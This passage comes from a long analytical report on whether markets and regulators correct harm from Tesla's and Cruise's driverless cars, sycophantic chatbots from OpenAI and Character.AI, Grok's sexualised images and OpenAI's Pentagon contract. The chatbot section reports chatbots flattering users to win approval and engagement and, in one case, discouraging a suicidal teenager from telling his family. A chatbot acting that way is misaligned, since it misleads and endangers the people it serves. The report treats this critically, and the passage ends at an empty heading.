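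Tesla can also say that it eventually delivered driverless cars. Its robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to monitor them, and now make many trips with no one supervising from inside. But that did not give early buyers of Full Self-Driving what they had paid for. Chief executive Elon Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had bought it.

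### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

By early November 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service was in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California (Yan, 2026, in the Chinese magazine *Caijing*). It opened in San Antonio on 9 November (CultureMap San Antonio, *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio*, 2026), less than a month after Waymo had opened to everyone there. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

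In October Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without a safety monitor, while Waymo had averaged about 406,000 a week. However, Waymo's figure was from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that period, seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000. Tesla's coverage may also be smaller than it appears. The creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a community project, said that Tesla's Houston map included downtown places that its cars would not serve (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*).

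In November Tesla began selling the Cybercab, a two-seat car without pedals or a steering wheel, for $29,990 plus $299 a month for its driving software (Klender 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Nobody inside can take over, so Tesla will have a much harder time blaming a person in the car for a crash.

### Why one window closed in weeks and another lasted years

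The California DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after a crash but took more than three years to rule on Tesla's marketing, mainly because Cruise needed driverless permits to operate and Tesla did not. The DMV could suspend those permits immediately if it saw an unreasonable risk to the public, and asking for a hearing would not have paused the suspension. The suspension had no set end, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had fixed the problems (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). California did not require such permits for Level 2 systems like Tesla's, because a human was driving. The DMV therefore had to prove its case against Tesla's advertising while Tesla kept selling.

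Who counts as the driver also affects how people interpret a crash. The Cruise car that dragged a woman had nobody in it to blame, but the person at the wheel of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving is supposed to be watching. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes involving Teslas that were using the system in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla kept selling the system, whereas Cruise had lost its permits over a crash that the victim survived.

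Visible injuries matter more as a fleet grows because they happen more often. Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before its first pedestrian injury. A single event cannot establish a rate, but if such a crash happened once every 5 million miles on average, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would have one about once a year, and a fleet driving Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week would have one about every nine days. A robotaxi company that expands before its cars are safe therefore shortens the time it can keep operating them. Tesla's driver-assistance customers drove far more miles than Cruise's fleet, but crashes did not stop Tesla quickly because the law treated the customers as the drivers.

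These explanations fit the three companies, but three cases are too few to establish a rule. Waymo had a longer history, a richer parent and a more careful approach than Cruise, and any of these could explain why it lasted longer. Luck also mattered, because a human-driven car knocked the woman into the path of Cruise's robotaxi. Argo AI's closure shows that a company can fail in this business without hiding a crash. Tesla differs from the other two in many ways, including its profitable car business, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of licensing.

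### Gains and losses

Cruise did not profit from expanding quickly, but Tesla probably profited from calling its software "Full Self-Driving". The Florida verdict equals the revenue from about 30,000 sales of the option at its 2024 price of $8,000. Tesla's February 2023 recall of the software alone covered about 363,000 cars, and the company fixed the problem with a wireless update. Some of those owners would have bought the software under a more modest name, so only part of the revenue came from misleading them.

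Neither Cruise nor Tesla drove Waymo out of the market. Waymo kept its permits when Cruise lost its own, and it grew rapidly afterwards. Tesla's marketing may have taken sales from carmakers that described similar systems more modestly, but GM and Ford did not copy Tesla's name for its system, calling theirs Super Cruise and BlueCruise.

Cruise lost its robotaxi business but kept technology and engineers. Tesla kept its customers, most of the money and the driving data from their cars, which helped it develop the robotaxis that now compete with Waymo's.

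Both corrections came too late for the people in the crashes. Benavides Leon had been dead for six years when the jury reached its verdict. Even suspending Cruise the morning after the San Francisco crash could not have prevented the injuries there. The DMV had its chance to prevent them in August, when it responded to the fire-truck crash by asking Cruise to take half its cars off the road.

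## Chatbots tuned to please and to keep users talking

Someone whom a chatbot flatters may enjoy it and come back the next day, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi knows at once that something has gone wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes *sycophancy* as a pattern in which a model seeks approval with "overly flattering or agreeable" answers instead of better ones. OpenAI was the careful company in the market for AI-text detectors, but in 2025 it released versions of ChatGPT that were sycophantic enough to alarm its own staff. Character.AI, a smaller company, offered conversations with invented companions, and many of its users were children.

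### How training rewards flattery

A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text, and its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of them, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

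Users' ratings are helpful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like agreement. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the developer's main signal and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If the ratings count for a tenth as much as the main signal, the candid answer wins 8.6 to 7.9. If they count for half as much, the flattering answer wins 11.5 to 11. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings count for more than a third as much as the main signal, so a developer can make a model sycophantic by raising that weight, even without wanting flattery.

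Developers then choose between versions of a model with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare how they respond. If the developer looks at how often people return, a version that keeps them talking has an advantage. These tests are also bad at revealing rare harm. If a version turned 1% of users into daily visitors and seriously harmed one in 10,000, a test on 20,000 people would gain about 200 daily visitors and seriously harm about two people. If those two talked to the chatbot for hours because they believed it had revealed a secret to them, they would count as successes in the test.

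### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update changed the model's memory, included newer data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

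Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had created many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH had also done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

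The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and warned that it felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which some testers felt that the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI overruled the testers because the numbers looked good.

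Users complained immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day. HH had been live for about five days.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". In its first statement, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

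### The version that stayed

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this fault in "the last couple of" updates. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than four months after GG's release.

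HH probably failed so quickly because its flattery was absurd. People enjoy praise only when they believe it, so users are likely to protest against crude flattery but not the subtler kind.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

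These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, though the two groups may overlap. These figures don't show how often ChatGPT was the cause either, and without an equivalent estimate for GPT-4o, they don't show whether the new model helped. There is better evidence for GPT-5 from Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

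Some customers disliked the safer model because they found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

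GPT-4o itself remained available because its fans had persuaded OpenAI not to remove it. They protested again when the company announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The number could be several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users.

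Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. Eight state attorneys general also sued it on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

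### Character.AI and its young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. The chatbot opened to the public in 2022. People talk to "characters", mostly created by other users, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and supposed therapists. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

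The company knew that it had young users. Its records showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of those users had given an age under 18, according to a notice from state attorneys general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Minors probably made up more than a tenth of users, because the states say the company did not check ages adequately. Sherwood News cites figures showing that 52% of the site's adult US visitors in late 2025 were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share.

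In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both founders and dozens of employees back to Google. Much of the money went to the company's shareholders. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at the age of 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. It was the first lawsuit to link a death to Character.AI, and it came weeks after the founders left the company.

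Minors could chat freely with the characters for another thirteen months. Lawsuits moved slowly, partly because Character.AI tried to send some of them to private arbitration. One parent testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company had warned her family of years of appeals if they refused to arbitrate, and had then refused to take part in the arbitration.

In October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. Many teenagers were upset. State officials objected that the ban missed minors the company failed to identify, and that the company or a future owner could reverse it at any time. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026. Character.AI settled with Garcia and other families around the same time, and the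 courts closed those cases in October.

### Twelve million users and no profit

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive said in a sworn statement that it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the service, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Its August revenue was $5.3 million, slightly more than half from subscriptions and most of the rest from advertising, and it was losing $8–9 million a month.

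On average, Character.AI lost money on each hour of conversation, even before paying employees and lawyers. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If all 12 million monthly users had spent two hours a day on the service, they would have used it for 720 million hours a month. Each hour would then have cost about 1 cent in computing and earned about 0.7 cents. Most monthly users did not use it every day, so both amounts were higher, but the ratio between them is the same.

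It is therefore hard to say how much of the bankruptcy was a correction. The company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that it also told the court the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. It is also unclear how many users the company lost by banning minors. In January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put the monthly audience at over 20 million, but that figure came from an outside source and may not be comparable with the sworn figure of 12 million.

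On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. Together the bids come to less than 2% of what Google paid two years earlier. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s and still needs court approval.

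### Do people prefer flattery, and does it hurt them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on trust and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ detectably by gender, agreeableness or experience with AI.

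People do not always do what they say they will, but in OpenAI's A/B test the users who received HH did return more often, which supports the finding. The public reaction to HH does not fit this pattern. The people who complained may have been unrepresentative, or many users may have tired of the flattery once others pointed it out.

Evidence on lasting harm is weaker. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. Voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had worried about it because it sounds more human. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely or distressed people may have turned to ChatGPT more.

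However, Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, cites a group of six studies from 2024 in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and better than watching YouTube. Companions may relieve loneliness for an evening but still leave people more isolated after a year. To find out whether sycophancy itself does lasting damage, researchers would have to randomly assign people to flattering or candid chatbots for many months.

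### When customers enjoy the harm

A seller's reputation suffers only if cheated buyers find out, and a flattered user may never find out. Like Workado's customers, the user is poorly equipped to catch the error, because someone who could judge a business plan would not have needed to ask about it. Flattery also raises an exploitative company's income, while a careful company loses income when customers find its candid model cold, so exploitation is more likely to pay. Any correction then has to come from someone other than the satisfied customer, such as a bereaved parent, a journalist or a regulator.

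One reply is that adults are entitled to what they enjoy. OpenAI's staff debated this in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's models and many Replika customers had fallen in love with their chatbots. Some employees argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. Others, including the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, thought the risk was too great. Krueger later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. The argument for freedom has some merit, since most users seem to come to no serious harm and many find comfort. OpenAI also makes a commercial version of this argument, saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

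But the argument depends on users knowing what they are choosing. Someone who asks whether an idea is good usually wants a true answer, even if false praise feels pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the default model without announcing how its personality would differ, so users had not chosen the new personality. People who select a "friendly" setting, or who campaigned to keep GPT-4o after months of publicity about its flattery, have a better claim to have chosen what they got. It is harder to decide how much weight their choice deserves when attachment to the model is one of the harms in question. The argument also does not cover children, or people other than the user who may be affected, such as a partner who no longer gets an apology.

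### What each company gained and kept

OpenAI gained little from HH, which raised use for five days and embarrassed the company badly. GG may well have been profitable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the updates of early 2025 increased use of ChatGPT, which grew from 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million by November. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that growth came from sycophancy. ChatGPT also improved in other ways, and it kept growing after GPT-5 replaced GG.

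Character.AI never made a profit, but its founders made a lot of money. They were paid about two years after the launch, before the first lawsuit over a death and more than a year before the ban on minors. Those who still had a claim on the company when it went bankrupt bore the losses. The founders could still lose some of their money, because Kentucky's suit names them personally.

There is no sign that either product drove a careful rival out of the market. Anthropic, which had tested for sycophancy for years, continued to grow. The pressure to copy these products appeared inside OpenAI, where managers saw the safer GPT-5 as a commercial problem within about two months of its release. OpenAI also moved towards the companion business it had once avoided, announcing in October 2025 that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Character.AI's popularity may have influenced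 that decision, but Turley's memo referred to competition in general.

OpenAI kept its users and income, though it could lose some of that income in the pending lawsuits. Character.AI's shareholders kept what Google paid them, and if the court approves the sale, the buyer will get the platform and its adult users' accounts.

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused the deaths of Adam Raine or Sewell Setzer, and the Garcia settlement means that none will in Setzer's case. If the families are right, both corrections came too late to prevent the deaths. Raine died the same month that OpenAI withdrew HH, and the version it restored had been the default while he was talking to ChatGPT about suicide.

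## Grok's sexualised images and the boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, two chatbot developers did things that were much easier for users to notice than a chatbot's flattery. In January Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, filled his social network X with sexualised pictures of real people. At the end of February OpenAI took a Pentagon contract after its rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Both events made international news, and anyone who objected could switch to another chatbot in minutes. App data from those weeks therefore give some idea of whether users punish a developer for conduct that mainly harms other people.

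### Nine days of images

xAI launched an image-editing feature for Grok on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Grok has a public account on X, so users could ask it there to alter a photo that someone else had posted. Many asked it to undress women and children or to put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results for everyone to see. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

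Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, counting images of men and children as well as women. That implies about three million sexualised images in total.

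The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither method could show whether an adult in a picture was real or had agreed to it, so the number of victims is unknown. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

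### Curbs that covered only X

On 8 January, ten days after the launch, X let only paying users create images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said that even paying users could no longer use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

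These restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people made far more images and could make sexual ones in private. In February an xAI executive told staff that the company had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, or 200 million a day, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). During the scandal, Grok's public account had posted about 490,000 a day, roughly 0.25% as many. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 6 billion were sexual or showed real people.

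Reuters found in February that Grok would still make near-nude images of real people. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were also publicly sharing instructions for getting around the restrictions.

xAI had invested little in preventing any of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X also has to assess the risks of its services every year under EU law, and none of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

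### Grok grew during the scandal

The research firm Apptopia estimates how many people use each chatbot's mobile app. Reuters reported, based on Apptopia's data, that Grok's US market share rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), also citing Apptopia, reported that Grok's share of daily US users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%.

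The two measures seem to differ only in which apps they include. Reuters' January shares for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok add up to 100%. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the same three apps at 45.3%, 25.2% and 15.2% of daily users, with smaller apps making up the rest. Dividing each of these shares by their total of 85.7% gives almost exactly Reuters' figures, so the 17.8% is probably Grok's share among the three largest apps. The shares below are of daily users across every app Apptopia tracks.

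Grok's share grew by about 27% on both measures in the month of the scandal. Its daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January.

The growth did not last. Grok's US downloads fell every month from February to July. Its daily users were still increasing in February but did not increase again until August. In July, Blacker (2026), Apptopia's analyst, reported that daily users had fallen by 28.2% since April. Grok's share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June. Apptopia appears to have added Meta AI to its list of apps during the year, which lowers every other app's share. Even without Meta AI, Grok's June share would have been only about 10%, less than before the scandal.

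Some of these people may have left because of the images, but the departures look more like people losing interest in a novelty, or finding a better product, than a delayed boycott. Users who were angry about the images had the most reason to leave in January, when Grok was growing. Blacker found that casual users were the ones leaving, and that more of those who remained were also using Claude and ChatGPT. Downloads recovered in August, when xAI released a new model, Grok 4.6.

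As with environmental violations, most of the victims were probably not customers, which may be why there was no boycott of Grok. Kantrowitz reports that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, while most of the sexualised images showed women.

### Did promotion on X explain the growth?

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters he suspected that cross-promotion with X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X displays Grok in its navigation bar and includes better access to it in some paid subscriptions.

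Promotion probably explains much of Grok's rise during 2025. Its share grew from 1.6% in January to 12.0% in December, or about 0.9 percentage points a month, before the scandal began. In January 2026 it grew by 3.2 points, more than three times as fast. The button promoting Grok had been there for months, so it can't easily explain why downloads doubled within days.

The two explanations also overlap, because each image Grok posted on X advertised what it could do. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed. The timing suggests that the scandal brought Grok new users, but it doesn't show how many wanted to make sexual images and how many were curious about an app in the news.

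The scandal did not stop xAI's owners from getting a high price either. In early February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, though Musk ran both companies, so this was not an independent buyer's judgment. According to Clubic, SpaceX later estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million (about $530 million, or 0.2% of the price). A Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to says French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

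### From the first images to a binding decision

| Date | Event | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | X limits Grok's images to paying users | 10 |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation | 14 |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders X and xAI to stop | 87 |
| 1 August | Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools takes effect | 215 |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | 329 |
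| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification tools takes effect | 338 |

Offlimits, a Dutch group that fights online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes the ruling as the first binding injunction from a European court against an AI image generator over sexual abuse content. The court banned the companies from making or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok while people could use it this way, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that xAI had argued it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

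The penalty for disobeying the order was €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each. The companies would reach that limit in 100 days and owe nothing more for disobeying after that. Losing Grok on X would probably hurt them more than paying the full €30 million, but the order applies only in the Netherlands.

Regulators opened investigations quickly but were slow to conclude them. Ofcom called X's January restrictions a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left it to investigate X. It then tested Grok on X with its own accounts. While gathering evidence, Ofcom also found that users could see some pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal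 content. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision, as its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The European Commission's investigation also had no outcome yet when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. In France, a wider criminal investigation of X passed to investigating judges on 7 May, after Musk ignored a summons in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

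Individuals sued sooner than governments did. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexual images of her, some of them based on childhood photos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Baltimore followed on 24 March, and Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual 'Deepfakes'* (2026) calls it the largest city to sue. In June the British MP Jess Asato filed a claim in London's High Court. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she asked the court to make xAI install permanent safeguards against sexual images of her.

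Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Both states want the companies to give up any gains from the violations and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). They also allege that xAI deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals (Le Fil IA, *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice*, 2026). If they can prove this, Grok's safety failures were a commercial strategy and not just carelessness. X's safety team replied that its rules prohibit such images, that users had deliberately got around its safeguards, and that it had since strengthened them.

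Only the Dutch case had produced a binding order by early December. New laws came almost as fast as decisions under the old ones. xAI failed to block Minnesota's law, which carries fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The EU now bars companies from offering AI systems without adequate safeguards against such images, as Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. A day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but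 unlike X, obscure websites can move to new domains, as spammers did.

### What Grok gained and kept

It is unclear whether xAI profited. The company was losing money before the scandal, and by June Grok had a smaller share of users than in December. Limiting images to paying users may have sold some subscriptions, but xAI has not published a figure.

Grok did not drive careful rivals out of the market. ChatGPT and Gemini remained larger, and Claude overtook Grok within months. None of the three is known to have copied Grok's public undressing of strangers in images. OpenAI did plan to allow erotic conversations, but it had announced the plan before the scandal.

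xAI's owners kept whatever the January growth had added to the price that SpaceX paid. The company appears to have kept few of the new users. No court had made it give up any income by early December, though Virginia and Oregon are asking for that.

Many victims could not undo the harm, because anyone could copy an image before X or its owner deleted it. A young woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from a single photograph of her, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. She and other plaintiffs want better safeguards as well as money. X's restrictions on Grok's public account would not have protected her from someone using Grok in private.

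### The contract that Anthropic refused

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and the defence secretary called the company a risk to national security. Hours later OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon instead, under a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

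Sam Altman said the contract contained the core protections Anthropic had wanted, including human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. It is therefore disputed whether OpenAI was less careful than Anthropic, and harm from the contract was still only a possibility. But many users thought OpenAI had behaved badly, and they spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted instructions for moving to Claude.

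### A large rise in a small number

On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% from the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Lee (2026) reported these figures for the analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so even a fourfold increase may affect only a small share of users. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls ChatGPT each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove about 1.2% of users instead of 0.4%.

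ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the weekend drop was probably routine. New downloads also fell less than the headlines suggested. They had risen by 14% on Friday, so after falling 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday they were about 6% below Thursday's level. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a day, but writing an angry review is much easier than giving up a product.

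### Why Claude kept growing

Claude's US downloads doubled in two days and passed ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. Its income from in-app purchases rose by 60% over the same two days, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

Claude's growth continued for months. Its share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). In August its share fell to 14.4%, still eleven times the December figure. Its daily users that month were 12.4% below their June peak, and its downloads were 57% below their March peak.

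Anger at OpenAI does not explain all of this. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and had risen to 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. It stayed in the top ten after that, and the Pentagon dispute lifted it to first. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting people import a chatbot's memory of them. Some people with no opinion on military AI may have tried Claude because the president had attacked it.

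Most of the newcomers did not leave ChatGPT for good. In January, 58.3% of Claude's US users also used ChatGPT, and that share had grown by May, according to Apptopia's June report. Only 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude in May, up from 1.4% in January. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Its data cover consumers' phones, not business customers, among whom Claude was stronger.

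ChatGPT's share of daily US users was falling long before the contract. Apptopia reported in March that it fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. Google's main advantage was being able to build Gemini into Android phones and its search engine.

The uninstalls are the best evidence that conscience mattered. Neither an advertisement for Claude nor a new feature is likely to quadruple deletions of ChatGPT from one day to the next. Claude's later growth depends much more on whether people liked it once they tried it. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's users were unusually engaged even before the dispute. In March its heaviest users spent an average of 139 minutes a day in the app, up from 98 in February, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market*.

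### How much the reactions cost

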